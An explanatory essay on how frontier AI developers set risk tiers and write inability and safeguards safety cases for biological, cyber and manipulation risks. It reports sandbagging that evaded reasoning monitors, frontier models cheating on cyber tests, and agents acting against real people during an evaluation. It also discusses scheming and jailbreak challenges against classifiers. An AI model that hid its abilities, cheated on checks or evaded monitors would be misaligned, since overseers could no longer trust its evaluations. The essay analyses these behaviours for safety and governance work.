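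OpenAI has three tiers for this kind of risk. A Tier 1 model offers little beyond what people could find with a search engine, or gives experts minor help. A Tier 2 model gives novices with a basic technical background enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. A Tier 3 model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, when connected to laboratory equipment, carries out the full engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention.

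OpenAI measures the help in Tier 2 against the tools available in 2021. Fixing the year is sensible because if each new model were compared with whatever was freely available at the time of testing, it would seem to add little to the one before. A company could then stay in Tier 1 while the help available to novices kept growing.

The line between the first two tiers is less clear in OpenAI's examples. A Tier 1 model may give step-by-step procedures with specific parameters and troubleshoot common failures without being asked. A Tier 2 model gives detailed information that enables successful troubleshooting. A model that guided a student through a protocol could fit either description. The framework doesn't include OpenAI's cutoff scores, so an outside reader can't tell which tier such a model would be in.

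Suppose a new model scores just below the Tier 2 threshold and expert red-teamers disagree about whether it belongs there. OpenAI treats unclear cases as having crossed the threshold, so it would put the model in Tier 2. It would then add safeguards and judge the remaining risk by the scale and probability of harm. If that risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further mitigations reduce it. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI records why, along with the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons would fail, such as a jailbreak that reliably defeats the biology filters.

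No published criterion exists for this last step. The threshold of 50 deaths sets how severe an incident must be to count, but not what probability of such an incident is acceptable. The objective in Buhl and colleagues' sketch specified both a number of deaths and a yearly probability of one in ten million. Because OpenAI's document specifies only the number of deaths, OpenAI could call a risk acceptable at one in a million or at one in a hundred without contradicting it.

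A model in Tier 1 also needs a safety argument, because the minor help that Tier 1 allows might be enough for an expert who is already close to being able to kill 50 people.

OpenAI's public summary has other gaps under Measure 4.1. It gives no tiers for harmful manipulation, although the Code requires them for this and three other risks. OpenAI considers manipulation better handled by monitoring after release than by testing before it, which may be reasonable. The summary also doesn't estimate when OpenAI will reach the next tier. The AI Office is entitled to the unredacted framework and may have seen both the manipulation tiers and the estimates.

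There is also no Tier 4. OpenAI has since rated GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework, and the definitions of Critical and Tier 3 overlap heavily. If a model is in Tier 3 for any risk, the company has to define a higher tier for that risk.

### Anthropic's tiers for the same risk

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to comply with a new California law, and now also uses it for the EU Code. The framework is separate from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary. The announcement lists cyber offence among the risks that the framework divides into tiers. Claude Mythos Preview went unclassified in April 2026 because there was no cyber threshold, so that gap seems to have been in the voluntary policy.

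Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, shows the tiers in use. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. CB-1 is close to OpenAI's Tier 2 but sets a somewhat higher bar, because OpenAI's definition doesn't require help with deployment. A model reaches CB-2, which is close to Tier 3, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists now needed to develop a new weapon. CB-2 has no counterpart to OpenAI's alternative route into Tier 3, through automated laboratory work.

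Anthropic publishes threshold scores for some of its tests. For CB-1, it considers a score above 0.80 notable on two long virology tasks, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. On a test of designing DNA that evades screening by gene synthesis companies, the model met every criterion for one pathogen out of ten, short of even the "low concern" mark, which requires all ten. Anthropic concluded that the model may have crossed CB-1 and applied the corresponding safeguards.

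CB-2 was harder to measure. Experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to a world-leading specialist's. The biologists' median was 2, and nobody gave a 4. In another exercise, teams of biologists used AI to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease, and graders could not reliably tell the generalists' work from the specialists'. This is some evidence that the model can substitute for expertise. Anthropic still placed the model below CB-2, citing weak original ideas and mistakes that only an expert would catch, but kept the extra restrictions on biological research from the previous model.

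Anthropic has two tiers for manipulation, a risk for which OpenAI has no public tiers. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than 50% of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors. It reaches Tier 2 if it can run the whole deceptive campaign with less than 10% human oversight, and can build relationships, exploit trust and shift people's beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

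Anthropic used two simulated campaigns, one to depress voter turnout and one to inflame social divisions, to test a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training. The model scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, within the range associated with Tier 2. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the scores were near the test's ceiling and the targets were simulated users.

Both reasons are sound, but they also suggest that the tier was not measurable as the Code requires. Anthropic had set a boundary that depends on real people's trust but had no test that involved real people. It also handled doubt in the opposite way from CB-1, where doubt was enough to put the model in the higher tier. If unclear results had to be assigned to the higher tier, Mythos 5.1 would count as Tier 2 for manipulation. Anthropic has only two tiers for this risk, so a finding that the model had reached the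 second would have obliged the company to write a third.

### Letting providers choose their own tolerance

Samwald and colleagues set no maximum level of risk. CSET acknowledges that each provider decides how much risk is acceptable, and that commercial interests could make providers less cautious. In its view, setting the criteria in advance protects against this, because a company then cannot adjust its tolerance when it wants to release a model.

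A year later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still found that company frameworks had "weak teeth". The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, acknowledged that five large developers had published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but said these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority.

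CSET's argument works fairly well for the tiers, but much less well for the later decision about whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI has published its definition of Tier 2, so it would find it awkward to claim that a model that coaches novices through making a known pathogen belongs in Tier 1. But it has not said how much risk may remain once a Tier 2 model has safeguards, so it can decide that at release without changing its framework. Setting a criterion early restrains a company only if the criterion is precise enough for someone to notice when the company changes it.

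Companies can also change the tiers. A provider must have its first framework in place within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release. After that, it may update the framework as appropriate, as long as it explains each change in a log and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. The Code requires no waiting period between changing a tier and releasing a model under the new definition. A company that moved a boundary after seeing its results would leave a record of the change, but that is weaker protection than CSET describes.

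The AI Office could supply some of the missing strictness. Providers have to justify how their tiers *ensure* that risks are acceptable, and the Office could reject vague criteria on the grounds that they don't ensure anything. It is unclear how strict the Office will be. A Commission official quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* said it intends to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Outsiders will see little of that dialogue, because providers have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET regrets this limit.

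### A boundary or an argument

Before release, a provider needs a boundary for each tier, a high-level description of the tier's mitigations, and a justification of how the whole system keeps risk acceptable. This goes further than an ordinary if-then commitment, but one general justification can cover every tier, so the provider doesn't have to argue separately that, for example, vetting users and filtering answers would make a Tier 3 biological model safe enough to release.

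The detailed argument comes later, in the Model Report. Under Measure 7.2, the provider must fully justify why the particular model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, the provider must update the report.

A provider could draft this justification for each tier in advance, leaving gaps for the test results. The drafts would in effect be a set of branches. The conditions for failure are especially suited to early drafting, because many of them, such as a stolen copy of the weights or a new kind of jailbreak, don't depend on the model's scores. METR (2025) has released a free template for the whole framework, based mainly on the chapter, with places for the acceptance decision, the mitigations and the estimated dates of higher tiers. The Code does not require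 providers to go further and write an argument for a tier that no model has reached.

### A risk that no tier covers

A model may also turn out to be dangerous in a way its developer had not listed. Samwald and colleagues anticipate this by requiring open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and emergent properties. They also require providers to reassess the framework when material changes in a model's abilities cast doubt on the framework's adequacy.

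A provider that identifies a new systemic risk needs tiers or some other criterion for it. Without one, the provider cannot determine that the risk is acceptable, and under Measure 4.2 it may not proceed without that determination. Read strictly, this means the provider must stop by default until it has a criterion for the new risk.

The stop may be short, because the provider writes the missing criterion itself, after seeing the model's results and with a release date in mind, and can then judge the model by it. CSET thought predefined criteria would remove this flexibility, but the provider still has it for risks that nobody predicted. Samwald and colleagues do not require an outside reviewer to approve such a criterion, or ask the provider to apply a wider margin to it.

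## Writing the inability argument in advance

A developer can prepare an inability argument for a model in the lowest tier before training it. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote such an argument for cyberattacks, leaving blanks for evidence about a specific model. They chose cyberattacks because researchers already understood the near-term risks fairly well, and inability because it is the simplest reason to think a model is safe. Developers in 2024 mostly relied on the same reasoning, but often reported test scores without stating it.

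### From the top claim down to a test score

The top claim is that deploying the model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues did not put a number on "unacceptable" because they thought nobody could yet reliably connect test scores to a numerical limit. They also assumed that someone else had already weighed the model's benefits and decided how much risk to accept. A developer therefore needs an acceptance criterion from elsewhere before using the template.

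Below the top claim, the argument divides attacks into conventional ones, which use techniques experts have already seen and understand well, and novel ones, which use methods nobody knows yet. These two categories cover every attack. For conventional attacks, the developer claims the model would not uplift attackers in any realistic setting.

Goemans and colleagues rank attackers on seven levels, from a novice with no technical skills to a nation state that spends up to $1 billion on an operation. By their definition, a model uplifts attackers if it lets them work at a higher level.

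A risk model combines an attacker with a method and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert finds and exploits vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure, such as the energy or water supply. This person might be a data analyst with little or no knowledge of cybersecurity. The next most skilled attacker is the cybersecurity apprentice, who has one to three years of professional experience. Both have up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend, so they differ mainly in skill.

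Nobody can safely test a model on a real power grid, so the developer uses capture-the-flag exercises as proxy tasks. The model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters, which makes grading easy. One set covers finding vulnerabilities and another covers exploiting them, each with a threshold based on what an apprentice can do.

The developer also chooses the evaluation settings. The model can work alone, with hints from an evaluator, or alongside volunteers who play the attacker. Experiments with volunteers come closest to the risk model, but they are expensive, and volunteers may be less determined than criminals. These experiments can also miss the risk from attackers who build the model into an automated agent that achieves more than they could by chatting with the model, so the developer needs automated tests too.

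The argument starts from the result that the model did not score higher than the apprentices. To get from this result to the top claim, the developer has to defend several side claims, such as that the risk models cover the scenarios that matter and that a model which fails the exercises would also fail in a real attack. Goemans and colleagues suggest supporting these with experiments, expert opinion or outside validation. They leave a few others as assumptions, including the claim that they have identified every main reason a test might miss an ability.

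### Filling in the template for an imaginary model

Suppose a developer is planning a model that it will offer only through its own servers. Before training the model, it recruits data analysts and cybersecurity apprentices and gives them 20 discovery tasks and 20 exploitation tasks, with only internet search to help. The analysts solve an average of 4 discovery tasks and 2 exploitation tasks. The apprentices average 10 and 8, and the developer uses their scores as the thresholds.

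After training, the model solves 6 discovery tasks and 3 exploitation tasks with hints from an evaluator. A new group of analysts, working with the model, solves 7 and 4. All these scores are below the apprentices', so the developer claims that the model cannot raise a non-expert to apprentice level.

The experiment with analysts matters because the model's own score doesn't show how well an analyst could do with its help. The model solved 6 discovery tasks and unaided analysts solved 4. If they had solved entirely different tasks, an analyst with the model might have solved 10 and matched an apprentice, even though neither could do so alone.

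The table shows how much of this the developer can write before training.

| Part of the argument | Imaginary model | Before training? |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Offering the model through the developer's servers poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Yes, once someone has defined "unacceptable" |
| Risk model | A data analyst finds and exploits vulnerabilities in a water company's systems | Yes, but new intelligence may change it |
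| Proxy tasks | 20 discovery and 20 exploitation exercises | Yes, if they stay out of the training data |
| Thresholds | 10 and 8 | Yes |
| Evaluation settings | Model with hints, and analysts with the model | Yes |
| Elicitation | Tools, scaffolding and fine-tuning | The method only |
| Scores | 6 and 3 with hints, 7 and 4 with analysts | No |
| Novel attacks | Monitoring, a revision procedure and an emergency shutdown | The plans and drills |

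Developers don't have to invent the exercises from scratch. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a set of 70 narrow cyber tasks graded on almost the same scale, with 18 at the non-expert level, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts.

Under the template, a model fails only if it scores higher than the apprentices, so a model that scores exactly 10 passes even though it already works at their level. The developer should require a lower score before anyone relies on the template.

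The human baseline is also ambiguous. Goemans and colleagues describe apprentices as having access to commercial AI models, but suggest measuring what they can do with internet search alone. If apprentices can use AI in the baseline test, the threshold will rise with each generation of models. OpenAI avoids this problem in its biological tiers by comparing models with the tools available in 2021.

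### Why the easiest scenarios come first

Combining seven kinds of attacker, four methods and three targets would already give 84 risk models. Goemans and colleagues want developers to look for all the unacceptable ones but to test at least the "easiest", those where the least sophisticated abilities are enough to cause harm. They argue that an AI model that cannot help with these is unlikely to be dangerous in the others.

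Failure on the easiest scenario shows that a model would fail harder ones only if tasks that are hard for people are also hard for models. That is often untrue. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* points out that AI fails at some tasks that people do quickly, and easily completes others that people find hard. In one set of tests in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones, so its poor result on the Easy challenges did not predict a worse one on the Hard challenges. The difficulty labels may have been wrong, but a developer has to make the same sort of judgement when choosing the easiest scenario.

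A model could also help experts more than beginners. An expert can spot and fix a mistake in the model's code, while a data analyst may get stuck. The analysts' failure in the worked example is therefore weak evidence of what a criminal group with ten years' experience could do with the model.

Some of that help would not even count as uplift, because an apprentice who uses a model to attack a hundred companies instead of one is still an apprentice. Goemans and colleagues recognise this gap and call for further work on attacks that become larger or more frequent. Until that work exists, a developer should probably add a few scenarios with skilled attackers and measure how much time the model saves them.

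The developer must also have correctly identified the easiest scenarios. Google DeepMind made a similar assumption in an inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case concerned scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals the developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause severe harm by scheming.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and others, gives counterexamples to the case that involved no stealth. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. Both were accidents, but they suggest that a model with access to the right system could do great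 damage without being good at hiding.

### Attacks nobody has foreseen

A developer cannot test for a method of attack that nobody has thought of. To support the claim about novel attacks, Goemans and colleagues instead have the developer show that it monitors how its model is used and the wider threat landscape, partly with help from government agencies and groups that share intelligence. The developer also has a written procedure for revising the safety case when something new appears, and an emergency protocol for taking the model offline.

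Monitoring and withdrawal provide no evidence about what the model can do, so they don't support the developer's claim that the model "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks". They are also safeguards, while an inability argument is meant to show that the model is safe without safeguards. Reviewers should therefore judge this part of the template as a small safeguards argument.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) expanded it into a hypothetical version with limits that a reviewer could check. In this version, the developer detects any novel attack within a day, revises the safety case, and takes the model offline within a day of finding that the top claim is false, with the whole process taking at most seven days. The developer claims that no new kind of attack has cost more than $1 billion in the week after its detection, so an AI-enabled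 one would not either.

Each step is open to doubt. Attackers try to avoid detection and sometimes exploit a vulnerability for a long time before anyone notices. A company might not follow its own protocol when a shutdown would cost it a lot of money. For illustration, Barrett and colleagues assign 60% confidence to detection, 90% to revision and 80% to shutdown. If the steps are independent, the chance that all three work is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 43%. To be 95% confident in a seven-part fragment of the argument, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each part.

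The limit on losses is no more certain. An attacker with CrowdStrike's access could do enormous damage within hours, and taking the model offline would not recall malware it had already written.

For truly unforeseen attacks, this part of the template is mostly a commitment, through the revision procedure, to write an argument later. Monitoring and shutdown can support an argument now if the developer has measured how quickly it detects attacks and has practised taking a model offline. But these measures limit how long a dangerous model stays available, not how much harm it does in that time. Barrett and colleagues similarly argue that the developer should assess the risk that its monitoring will miss something, but cannot do this convincingly for a harm it cannot describe. They suggest putting more emphasis on resilience.

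If the developer publishes the weights, it cannot keep even the promise, because people can run copies on private systems where nobody can monitor or withdraw them. A developer that keeps the weights can do much of the work early, for instance by timing a shutdown drill on its current model before training the next one.

### Why a low score might be misleading

A model may score badly because its testers did not try hard enough. Goemans and colleagues match the required effort to the attacker. For a sophisticated attacker, testers should give the model tools and scaffolding, fine-tune it, and keep adjusting until further work brings little improvement. They accept less effort for an unskilled attacker, such as a data analyst, but this is reasonable only if testers include the scaffolding the analyst could download as well as what the analyst could build. Even the testers' best effort may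 fall short of what a nation state could do with a private database of vulnerabilities.

Scores that testers collected for another purpose may understate a model's abilities, which can make them unsuitable for an inability argument. To compare models over time, AISI limits each attempt at its narrow tasks to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), and it warns that this limit understates what the models can do. It allows up to 100 million tokens in its longer simulated attacks, and performance would probably keep improving with more.

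Safety precautions may also hold scores down. AISI used to give agents internet access in some tests to imitate an attacker's tools, but tightened this access after agents in one test took action against real people (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). This made the tests safer, but an attacker would not work under the same restrictions.

The developer also has to test the version it will release. Some early comparisons of Claude Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 used an older internal version of Mythos and found the two models about equal at hacking. The version Anthropic gave to outside organisations was much stronger, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*.

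Sandbagging is harder to rule out, because the model itself holds back. Goemans and colleagues treated it as hypothetical and thought 2024 models were very unlikely to be capable of it. That judgement is out of date, because OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform when testers pushed it to, without being detected by the monitors that read its reasoning. The result doesn't show that the model sandbags without being pushed to, since OpenAI had set out to provoke the behaviour.

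The template addresses sandbagging by fine-tuning the model on examples of the task done correctly. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models, training some of them to underperform under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify which ones. The second team could not do this reliably, but training on a single correct example restored the full performance of every sandbagging model.

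The same training sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging too, so improvement is weak evidence that a model was hiding its ability. This hardly matters for an inability argument, which needs only the model's true score. But Taylor and colleagues created the sandbagging themselves, and sandbagging that arose on its own might be harder to train away. They also used questions with clear correct answers, whereas testers may have no correct example of a difficult attack that nobody has yet carried out.

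Even an accurate score may be a poor guide to real harm. Capture-the-flag exercises cover only some of the skills an attack requires, and a model with a low average may still have one dangerous strength. The model in the worked example solved 6 of 20 discovery tasks, but if all 6 involved the kind of software that water companies use, the average would understate the danger. Similarly, the reviewers of DeepMind's case thought the test results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in deployment.

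Proxy tasks can also overstate a model's ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks and all five cheated. A captured flag therefore doesn't prove hacking skill. Overstating ability is the safer error for an inability argument, though it could send a harmless model to a stricter branch.

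Goemans and colleagues also worry that evaluators under commercial pressure will choose tasks the model does badly on. Preparing the argument early helps, since nobody can test which tasks a model fails before the model exists. A developer could still guess from the previous model's results, so the reviewers should have a say in choosing the tasks.

### Scores close to the threshold

All these doubts matter more as a model improves. AISI, which helped write *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, considers the inability argument a good one for systems with low enough capabilities. But the paper warns that confidence in the argument should decrease as results approach the threshold. Near that point, it matters more whether the tests measure the real ability, whether the threshold is in the right place, and whether the model is sandbagging.

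The template can't represent this loss of confidence because its claims are either true or false. A model that solves 9 discovery tasks satisfies the same claim as one that solves 1. Goemans and colleagues suggest attaching probabilities to the claims in future work. In the meantime, a developer can add a buffer like Karnofsky's to its selection rule, for instance by agreeing to stop relying on inability alone if the model, or an analyst using it, solves 8 discovery tasks.

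This argument no longer works for leading models in cybersecurity. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network without human help. The template can still be used for weaker models, and AISI expects the approach to work for other kinds of harm. It also expects safeguards arguments for stronger models to include some inability claims, such as the claim that the model is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally.

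## Writing the safeguards argument in advance

A developer that can no longer argue that its model is unable to cause serious harm needs a safeguards argument. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for an imaginary AI assistant that people can use only through the developer's servers. Testers estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer uses that estimate to calculate the expected harm, and continues testing after release to keep the estimate current.

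The top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not add more than a set amount of expected harm, which the developer might measure in deaths or dollars per year. Three further claims support it:

- The assistant could push the risk above the limit only by helping novices along one specified route to harm. A novice has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000.
- While the safeguards are in place and the developer follows its procedures, help along that route stays within the limit.
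- The safeguards will stay in place.

The first of these is an inability claim, which the developer has to support with capability tests. If the model could also help experts, or help novices in a second way, the developer needs another argument for that danger.

### Measuring the effort

The imaginary assistant refuses harmful requests, and classifiers block those it fails to refuse. The developer checks users' identities, bans accounts, pays for reports of jailbreaks and updates its defences every 24 hours.

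Experts write harmful requests that represent the route to harm, and a red team tries to get the assistant to answer them. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards. Each tester's results form a curve showing how many requests they got answered in the time they spent. The developer combines the curves and extends the trend.

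Clymer and colleagues test account bans separately, because testers who keep losing their accounts have less time to look for weaknesses. In the main test, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their scores. A second team works out how large the penalty should be.

A lazy red team would make the safeguards look stronger than they are. The developer therefore hires people with a record of red-teaming, gives them at least the resources a novice would have, and pays them a bonus if they defeat the safeguards. They should own no shares in the company, since shareholders gain if the model goes on sale.

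### Turning effort into expected harm

The same formula gives the yearly risk with or without the assistant:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. An attempt means more than two weeks of work towards the harm. f(t) describes how much time people put into their attempts, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. To find the harm the assistant adds, the developer calculates the risk with the safeguarded assistant and subtracts the risk without any assistant.

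Only p(t) changes between the two cases. Suppose a novice using an unguarded assistant makes Q useful requests per day, and getting r requests past the safeguards takes E(r) extra days. If U is the success curve for the unguarded assistant and S is the curve for the safeguarded one, then:

S(r/Q + E(r)) = U(r/Q)

In words, the novice makes the same progress but takes longer. (The paper's printed formula for the risk without an assistant uses the unguarded assistant's curve. This is evidently a slip, because it would mean that an assistant with no safeguards adds no risk.)

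The numbers in this example are invented. Ten people a year make an attempt, and a successful attempt kills 1,000 people on average. A novice makes one useful request a day. The red team finds that getting each request past the safeguards takes two more days, so progress that would have taken 30 days now takes 90.

| Time spent on the attempt | Attempts per year | Chance of success with no assistant | With an unguarded assistant | With a safeguarded assistant |
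|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 7 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 90 days | 2 | 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 270 days | 1 | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| **Expected deaths per year** | | **12** | **175** | **30** |

A person who spends 90 days with the safeguarded assistant makes as much progress as someone who spends 30 days with the unguarded one, so both have a 0.5% chance of succeeding. Someone who spends only 30 days with the safeguarded assistant makes ten days' worth of progress, and Clymer and colleagues assume that nobody succeeds with less than two weeks of work.

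The unguarded assistant adds 175 − 12 = 163 expected deaths a year, and the safeguarded one adds 30 − 12 = 18. If the developer and its reviewers had set the limit at 20 added deaths a year, the safeguarded assistant would pass.

It passes only because the paper assumes, for simplicity, that the number of attempts is the same with and without the assistant. If five more people tried because the assistant existed, with the same mix of persistence, the expected deaths would rise to 45 and the assistant would add 33. Clymer and colleagues concede that some of their assumptions are false, but say that a developer can make all of them cautious. They also call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, many of them from expert surveys. The answer of 18 is no more reliable than the guess of ten attempts, but reviewers can at least see from the calculation which guesses the conclusion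 depends on.

### Keeping the estimate current

After release, many more people look for weaknesses, and some share what they find. The red team therefore keeps working and watches for published jailbreaks. If its results suggest that the risk will exceed the limit, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. The risk took three months to reach the limit, because novices need a long time to carry out an attempt. If repairs took a month, the developer would have about two months to notice the failure. Both figures are illustrative, and a real developer would have to work out its own.

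The prepared argument also has to specify when the month begins. In the paper's summary, it begins when the developer sees the risk rising towards the limit, but in the full safety case, it begins when the risk is already above the limit. Under the second version, the risk could stay too high for a month without anyone breaking a rule, so a developer should adopt the first.

None of this works for harm that someone could cause within days using a few answers from the model, which probably includes some cyberattacks. Clymer and colleagues leave these cases open.

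### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

OpenAI's standard for High models and Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) cover similar material but do not calculate expected harm. Anthropic wrote its report for the stricter safeguards it applied to Claude Opus 4.

| | Claim | Evidence | Level of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | The assistant adds less expected harm than a set limit | Red-team effort, capability tests and expert estimates | A cautious estimate stays below the limit for at least the next month |
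| OpenAI, High standard | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Tests of each safeguard and an assessment of the remaining risk | The Safety Advisory Group is confident, and OpenAI's leadership accepts the remaining risk |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Significant obstacles stand in the way of the likeliest routes to CBRN weapons | Red-teaming, automated tests and repair times | A qualitative judgement with no numerical target |

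OpenAI's standard requires the company to address every plausible known route to severe harm. OpenAI suggests measuring how often testers succeed with given resources, how accurately monitors detect misuse, and how long staff take to fix a known jailbreak. It used to rerun its capability tests on the safeguarded model but now calls that approach flawed. As Stein-Perlman explains in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, safeguards usually work against someone who simply asks for dangerous help, but this is little evidence that they work against someone who tries to get around them.

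Anthropic's report has more evidence because it describes safeguards the company had already built. Its argument starts from the assumption that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. If so, the main danger is a publicly known "universal" jailbreak, which works on most questions in a field without making the answers much worse.

In a public challenge, 339 people got an answer to the first of eight questions about chemical weapons past an earlier version of the classifiers. Only four of them got answers to all eight, and each needed at least 33 hours. Summed over the eight questions, successful answers scored about 69% as high as an unguarded model's. This gap may overstate how much jailbreaks damage a model's answers, because testers usually moved on as soon as an answer passed. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher than the unguarded model's.

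Anthropic also ran about 10,000 automated tests on the classifiers it was preparing to release, using known jailbreaks on 25 biology questions. The classifiers blocked 99.7% of the attempts. Anthropic found that it could train a new classifier in under an hour and evaluate it in another hour or two, although deploying it might take days.

From all this, the company estimated that an effective public jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or 36 to 73 days a year. A novice who needs months of steady help would keep losing access if those days were scattered, but could get more than a month of uninterrupted help if they came in one block, even if the estimate was correct. A prepared argument should therefore limit how long any one jailbreak may last, as well as the total time jailbreaks are available.

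### Does "sufficiently minimize" set a pass mark?

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced "stronger requirements" for what it means to sufficiently minimize a risk. The framework adds procedures and kinds of evidence, but Stein-Perlman calls its High standard "super vague" because it sets no required level of assurance. The vagueness matters more because OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can act without the Safety Advisory Group. The board can reverse that decision, but it also has no required level of assurance to apply.

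The best reply comes from Anthropic, which declined to set a numerical target for its own safeguards. Nobody has real-world statistics on AI-assisted attacks with such weapons, so Anthropic argues that nobody can yet confidently quantify the risk of catastrophe. A limit on expected deaths could then make guesses look more precise than they are. In the invented example, five extra attempts turned a pass into a fail.

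This is a good reason to leave a figure for total harm out of a policy, or at least not to rely on it alone, but a much weaker reason to leave out figures a developer can measure. These include the hours testers need, the share of misuse that monitors catch and the time staff take to make repairs. OpenAI already plans to set a threshold for each safeguard. If it agreed those thresholds with reviewers before training, and explained how each relates to the harm, "sufficiently minimize" would have a definite meaning for that model. The safeguards might fail, for example, if any tester gets a full set of answers within 40 hours, or if staff take more than five days to close a public jailbreak.

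Anthropic's policy at the time partly did this by requiring the company to "prespecify" evidence that would show its safeguards were working within the accepted range of risk. Anthropic listed what it would monitor, including public jailbreaks and leaked passwords, and promised to act within 30 days of a meaningful change. But the list contains no figures for how much change would count as meaningful. The company also explained its interpretation of the overall standard in the same report that concluded it had met the standard, so outsiders cannot tell whether it chose that interpretation before seeing the results.

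No outside body is about to supply the figures. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI offers to help establish practices that could later inform formal standards, but says it does not intend to impose requirements on developers.

### What the developer can settle before training

Experts can estimate some terms of the calculation, and reviewers can dispute the estimates, before anyone trains the model. These terms are the number of attempts, the damage from each success, the time people are willing to spend and their chance of success without the assistant, which are all facts about the world outside the company. The developer can't estimate the remaining terms this early. The unguarded success curve and the number of useful requests per day depend on the finished model's abilities, and the effort needed to get past the safeguards depends on both the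 model and its protections.

A developer can also write the claims, the set of harmful requests, and the rules for hiring and paying testers, and set the pass marks. The red-teaming has to wait, and the developer should reserve enough time for it. If the best testers in Anthropic's challenge needed 33 hours or more, a one- or two-day test will miss what they found.

Clymer and colleagues also recommend drills in responding to new jailbreaks. A developer can run these, like shutdown drills, on a model it already sells. In 2025, OpenAI gave drills a lower priority and put more effort into continuous red-teaming. Red-teaming finds weaknesses but doesn't show how quickly a developer can fix them, so a developer that promises repairs within a month needs drills as well.

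The developer also has to start on some of the safeguards themselves before the model's abilities are known. Data filtering, for example, has to happen before training. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey by the AI governance research group GovAI, lists it among five current practices. Other protections can come later, but Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company started putting its stricter protections in place when its latest model at the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet need them.

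### Why a stronger model may need new tests

Suppose the developer in the invented example trains a stronger model and gives it the same safeguards. They are as hard to get past as before, since the red team still needs two extra days per request, but the model's better answers double a novice's chance of success at every stage. The expected deaths with safeguards rise from 30 to 60, so the model adds 48 deaths a year and fails.

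The same problem affects Anthropic's point that jailbreaks make answers worse. An answer that loses a third of its detail may be useless from a weak model but still good enough from a strong one.

A stronger model may also be vulnerable to attacks that did not work on a weaker one. In its automated tests, Anthropic left out disguised requests that were too complex for the unguarded model to answer. That was reasonable for the model it was testing, but a more capable model might understand those requests, and its developer would then have to include them in the tests. Better understanding could also help the model recognise and refuse them, so the developer cannot predict the overall effect without testing.

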